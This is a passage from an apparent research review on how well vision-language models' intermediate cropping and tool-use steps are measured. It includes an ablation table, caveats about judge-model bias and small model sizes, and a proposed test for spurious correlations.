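| Context and reward | 79.4% | 86.7% | 53.1% |
| Reward only | 77.8% | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| Context only | 78.1% | 75.5% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 72.2% | 4.6% |

Between the first and last rows, the share of helpful crops on HR-Bench 8K falls by 48.5 points, while average accuracy falls by only 3.3 points. As with the masks of Mascharka and colleagues, the quality of an intermediate step changes a lot while the accuracy of the answers changes little.

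These percentages are based on another model's judgements rather than on annotated boxes. The judge model in Wang and colleagues' evaluation also wrote explanations for their training data, so it may rate crops like those their model learned to make more highly. Set-ups also differ. Hou and colleagues found that a model called Thyme used its tools on fewer than 10% of questions, while Wang and colleagues measured about one tool call per question. All the models trained or compared on cropping in these two papers are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

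None of these tests of intermediate steps deliberately varies a correlated feature. SpuriVerse does, but it scores only final answers. Its method could test a frozen module directly. For example, researchers could ask VISTA's sensor "Is it raining?" about matching sunny scenes with and without an umbrella, then compare its replies with the known weather.
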